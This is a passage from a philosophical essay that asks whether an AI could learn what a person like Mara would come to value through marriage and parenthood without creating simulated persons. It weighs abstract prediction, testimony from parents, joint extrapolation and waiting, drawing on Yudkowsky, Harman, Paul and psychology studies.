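Daniel can be harmed even if his copy feels nothing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI able to work out somebody's inner thoughts from his public behaviour might violate his privacy merely by thinking. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* also lists misrepresentation among the risks. If the simulated Daniel has an affair in 300 of the thousand runs, Mara may start checking the real Daniel's phone, though he hasn't done anything. He has no way to show the model is wrong about him.

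The rules that protect research subjects may not cover Daniel. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points out that many simulations of people don't count as research, such as an employer's model of which staff will burn out. An institution can therefore learn about people by simulating them and avoid the duties it would have if it consulted or experimented on them. The paper recommends stricter review for riskier simulations and says simulated people should supplement the participation of real ones, not replace it. Mara might begin by asking Daniel how he feels about having children.

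Daniel can agree to the use of his own data, but he probably can't agree on behalf of his copy. The copy starts the run with Daniel's memory of signing the form, so he seems to have consented too. But the investigators have to delete that memory, or he will know he is in a simulation. Research volunteers can also withdraw at any time, but the copy can't if he doesn't know he is in an experiment.

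Daniel could set conditions in advance, as people do when they tell doctors which treatments they would refuse. He might insist that the investigators step in if his copy is in despair, or that they keep the copy running afterwards. These instructions would protect the copy as long as he still wanted what Daniel wanted when he wrote them. But the runs are meant to let people change, and after twenty years of marriage and fatherhood the copy may want something different.

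The investigators would also have to ask the neighbours, and some would refuse. They could replace anyone who refused with an invented neighbour, which would protect the real one's privacy. The invented neighbour might still be a person, and nobody could have set conditions for him.

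## Can relational values be learned without creating anyone?

The investigators would have none of these obligations if they could find out what Mara would come to value without simulating her family. They might predict her values from general patterns, ask people who have already raised children, extrapolate real people together, or wait until she has had a family herself. Each method loses something the simulation was meant to provide, though for some purposes the loss hardly matters.

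### Predicting Mara without simulating her

In 2004 readers often asked Yudkowsky what he would do if the only way to model people was to simulate them in such detail that the simulations became people. He replied that he could imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating anyone in his head. He thought perfect prediction was impossible anyway, because random quantum events would make a person diverge from the model however fast the computer was. Even if everyone were a program on sealed hardware, nobody could know exactly how humanity would turn out without running the program.

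He therefore wanted the AI to predict only general features of what people would want, and to estimate how uncertain those predictions were. If conscious models were banned, the AI might predict individuals less accurately but still predict a whole population well. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would come to agree with some proposition. He thought this might be enough for "emergency first aid" until people could vote on such questions directly.

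Large groups are easier to predict because individual surprises cancel out. Suppose a simple model gives everyone an 80% chance of agreeing. It can't say whether Mara will agree. But if people's chances are independent, the share who agree in a group of 2,700 will be within two percentage points of 80% about 99% of the time:

2.576 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,700) ≈ 0.02

Among eight billion people, this kind of variation would be negligible. An AI that was still unsure by two points would have to be unsure about the model itself. Adding people wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, because if the model is wrong about how children change their parents' priorities, it will be wrong for all parents.

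An AI acting for humanity may need to know only that 80% of people like Mara come to put their child before their work. That figure would also be useful to Mara, but she would still have to guess whether she is among the 80%.

Yudkowsky also worried that, besides reducing accuracy, the ban might systematically bias the results, stop the extrapolation from starting, or prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide about particular moral questions, such as what counts as a conscious simulation. If people's wishes proved too unpredictable, it would make no sense to speak of what humanity wanted, and his proposal would fail. He told readers to ask him about the problem again in a year.

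Such a bias seems likely to affect relational values. An AI might predict fairly well what Mara would think of a new tax once she understood it, because that depends mostly on what she already cares about. What she would care about after raising a child also depends on the child. If the AI includes only the changes it can predict with confidence, it will include more changes that come from better understanding than from relationships, and the extrapolated Mara will be more solitary than the real Mara would become.

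Yudkowsky returned to the subject about eight years later, in comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that asks whether Sobel's objections apply to coherent extrapolated volition. He describes an AI that watches someone and builds an abstract model of how they make decisions. Suppose a man is about to drink bleach that he thinks is water. The AI can keep the model's values, replace its beliefs with more accurate ones, and see that the man would want water instead. This works because learning about the bleach doesn't change what he values. Raising a child would change what Mara values, so the AI would also have to know how children change people.

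In another comment, he imagines the AI comparing the lives a person might lead. He says the model of those lives "had better be abstract", because otherwise the AI might create people while deciding whether to create them. But he admits he has no good idea how an AI could judge conscious experiences without having any. Becoming less puzzled by consciousness had not much helped him to "accurately model things getting wet without modeling any water".

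Some abstract models are obviously safe because they contain nothing that could be mistaken for a person. In the toy equation for the weight Mara gives to other people's needs, a single number, r, represents her daughter, and Mara is also represented by a single number. The investigators could estimate r from real families, then add terms for the child's health, the parents' income and so on. This would improve the forecast without creating anyone, at least for a long while. The risk of creating someone returns if they want to predict what a particular girl would say to her mother on a particular evening, because a model that could do this might have to work much as the girl would.

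One reader quotes Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which advanced civilisations face the same choice. They can usually predict how a ruling clique or a whole society will react with the right equations. But sometimes they can get useful answers only by simulating the individuals, and the simulated people then have as much right to live as anyone else. Equations may be enough if Mara wants to know the odds, but they may not be if she wants to know what would happen to her.

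### Asking people who have done it

Real parents can report how raising a child affected them, and asking them doesn't require creating anyone. Harman defends relying on such reports with the example of a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it says it gave them an amazing experience, unlike anything they had expected, and they all seem to lead more fulfilling lives afterwards. You can know opening the box is worthwhile without having any idea what is inside.

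Harman then applies this to Cecile, who can't imagine loving anyone as parents say they love their children, or being as tired as they say they are. Cecile can still ask both parents and older people without children what they gained and lost. Parents' reports differ much more than the reports about the box, but Harman thinks this leaves Cecile unsure only about which kind of parenthood she would have. She may know a good deal about the value of each kind.

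Paul thinks testimony can't tell Cecile what she most needs to know. Hearing that Vegemite resembles Marmite doesn't help someone who has tasted neither. Paul also doubts that statistics could replace this knowledge. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because surveys find that parents are, on average, less satisfied with their lives. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own feelings play no part in her decision. Harman objects to such surveys because the value of parenthood may have little to do with everyday happiness.

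Paul's objection matters less to the investigators, who only want to know what Mara would care about. Paul concedes that you could decide in the usual way if a perfect physical duplicate of you had the child first and told you how to value each outcome. The run is supposed to provide something close to this, though Paul dismisses it as science fiction. A real mother is a less perfect duplicate of Mara, so the question is how much accuracy Mara loses by asking someone else.

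Psychologists have tested whether another person's report helps people predict their own feelings. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Time reports that some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his age, home town and favourite film, while the others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. The women who saw the rating made better predictions. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, had a similar result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that accuracy improved by 30 to 60 percent.

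The speed-date comparison involved only 25 women, but the result makes sense, because a report can include things that people forget to imagine. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people won a prize and then had to do a tedious task. Other participants, who knew what the prize was, predicted their own feelings badly, apparently because they didn't think about the tedium. Those who knew only how one earlier participant had felt predicted their feelings well. Similarly, a tired father's report will include the laundry, which Mara might leave out when she imagines having a baby.

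However, she might not believe him. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, asked people to imagine having had kidney disease for a year. Real patients rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, hardly lower than the participants' own 6.8. Participants who knew only the patients' average made the closest predictions, but they still expected to be less happy than the patients were. A description of dialysis made people more pessimistic, even if they also knew the average. In a later study, it made no difference whether the average supposedly came from 10 patients or 1,000.

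None of these participants developed the disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that the participants would have felt as the patients did. If that assumption is right, Mara will probably give parents' reports too little weight, because she already knows a lot about nappies and sleepless nights. The investigators can avoid this mistake by using the reports in their forecast without asking Mara what she thinks of them.

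People also tend to overrate asking someone they know. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found in *Predicting what we will like* that a stranger's reaction was sometimes as useful as a friend's. This is encouraging if Mara has no friends with children, but liking something for the first time is very different from changing one's priorities over twenty years.

A mother may be as tired and cheerful as she expected, but be surprised that she no longer wants to run the company. To learn about values, the investigators could ask many women about their priorities at thirty and again at fifty. They would need both surveys because people remember their past feelings poorly and may remember their past priorities no better. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also mentions the possibility that a transformative experience makes people forget what life was like for them before it. The surveys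 should be anonymous. Harman points out that for too long people did not discuss rates of postpartum depression publicly, and that many women still don't talk openly about how hard breastfeeding can be.

The investigators could then look for mothers who were like Mara at thirty and see how they had changed. The difficulty is that close matches soon run out. If each trait they match on halves the group, ten traits leave:

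1,000,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 977 mothers

Matching on twenty traits leaves about one woman. She would be a very good match for Mara, but she had one particular child, and her life could have gone differently with a different child. Matching on fewer traits gives a more reliable average, but for women who are less like Mara.

The traits they match on should include priorities at thirty, because the study of first-time parents suggested that women who later have children may already care less about achievement than women who don't.

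Marriage may be easier to learn about this way, because some of the witnesses know the prospective spouse. If Mara wants to know what twenty years with Daniel would do to her, she could ask his former girlfriends, his brother and the friend who shared a flat with him for six years. They would tell her different things, and some of them would be unfair to him, but they would all be drawing on experience of the real Daniel rather than inventing a husband.

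### Extrapolating people together

Yudkowsky's formula, in which people have "grown up farther together", suggests another way to avoid inventing husbands. His extrapolation is supposed to include everybody alive, so each person is a focal person as well as part of everyone else's surroundings. On a smaller scale, if Mara and Daniel both agree, the investigators could extrapolate the two of them together and learn what each would come to value.

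This has advantages for couples who already exist. The designer doesn't get to choose the husband's temperament, and the investigators have years of evidence about how the couple treat each other. The results are also easier for the real Mara to use. She can't inherit love for a simulated daughter she has never met, but she already lives with Daniel, so she can use a finding that she would come to rely on his judgement or grow tired of his jokes.

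Simulating the members of a community together takes far fewer simulated figures than simulating them one at a time. Suppose thirty neighbours want to know what they would value after another ten years on the same street. If the investigators simulate each neighbour separately, with the other twenty-nine as secondary figures, they need 30 × 30 = 900 figures, compared with 30 if they simulate everyone together.

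Detailed copies of even thirty willing people may be persons, just as invented neighbours may be, and the originals can't consent on the copies' behalf. Including real people settles whose lives the investigators extrapolate, but the investigators would also have to keep the models abstract to avoid creating anyone. For example, they could estimate from other couples how far spouses' priorities tend to converge, and apply the estimate to Mara and Daniel. That would make the forecast less accurate about their marriage.

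A joint extrapolation also becomes less realistic the longer it lasts. Over twenty years Mara and Daniel will make new friends, and they may divorce and marry other people. Nobody can ask Mara's second husband for permission if she hasn't met him yet. The method therefore works best for a few years of a settled relationship, or for a community that few people join or leave.

It can't provide Mara's child, because there is no child to model or to ask. The investigators could work out which combinations of Mara's and Daniel's genes are possible, but they couldn't predict from any of these how the girl would behave at fifteen. To find out, they would have to simulate her growing up, which is what they were trying to avoid.

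Simulating a child seems objectionable even in adoption, where the child already exists. If Mara and Daniel hope to adopt a particular six-year-old boy, the investigators can learn what he is like. But he is too young to agree to a copy of him living through the next twenty years, and it is hard to see how anyone else could agree for him. An abstract forecast based on what has happened in similar families would be less objectionable.

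Even babies who already exist fit badly into this scheme. Yudkowsky feared that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes in isolation, it might turn the baby into something very strange, because the baby doesn't want to become an adult human. Its genes and parents lead it there. He thought other people's wishes should probably have some influence over how babies develop, but that future people might disagree. A baby's extrapolated values would then depend partly on what its parents wanted for it, and the parents' values would depend on the baby.

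### Waiting to find out

The investigators could also admit that they don't know what Mara would value as a mother, and leave the question open until she becomes one. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this when people's future wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet. If the uncertainty became too great, he thought a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

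He also thought people should work out their own philosophies instead of consulting their extrapolated wishes. If they relied on the extrapolation for everything, they might get the reply "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." Mara may find out how much a child matters to her simply by raising one. In the meantime, an AI could help her with things she would want either way, such as staying healthy and not going bankrupt.

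Of these methods, only waiting could let Mara learn exactly what she would come to value, and it creates nobody except a real child she has chosen to have. But it can't help her make that choice. She also can't wait indefinitely, since she will probably be unable to conceive by her mid-forties. If she hasn't decided by then, the result will be much the same as deciding against it.

Paul suggests that people in this position can instead ask whether they want to discover what being a parent is like, however it turns out. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. One objection is that if the unknown value of parenthood could outweigh everything else, it could also outweigh the value of discovering it. Another is that the question doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and moving to a remote monastery. Marcus Arvan advises becoming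 more resilient, because beyond a certain point nobody can plan a life. That is probably sensible, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the options.

Other decisions allow some delay at a price. Suppose Mara is pregnant and has to choose between a permanent job with constant travel and a permanent job near home. The right one would be worth 100 to her and the wrong one 30, depending on what she comes to care about. She could also take temporary work, which is worth 80 in either case. These numbers are invented. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, a permanent job is worth 65 on average, so she should take the temporary work and wait. She should commit herself now only if her confidence p in one outcome is high enough:

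100p + 30(1 − p) > 80, so p > 0.71

Imperfect evidence can be enough for Mara to decide. If 75% of mothers who resembled her came to prefer staying near home, and she has no reason to think she is different, she should take the job near home. She doesn't need a simulation to make her 99% sure. The length of the wait also matters. If the temporary work is worth 3 less for each year she has to wait, a five-year wait reduces its value to 65, and she would do equally well by guessing at the start.

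An AI acting for a whole society would face more urgent versions of this choice. During an epidemic, it might have to advise whether to close schools, and its advice would depend partly on how people weigh children's time with their friends against their grandparents' health. It could ask parents and grandparents who already have an opinion, since it couldn't wait twenty years for Mara to form one as a mother.
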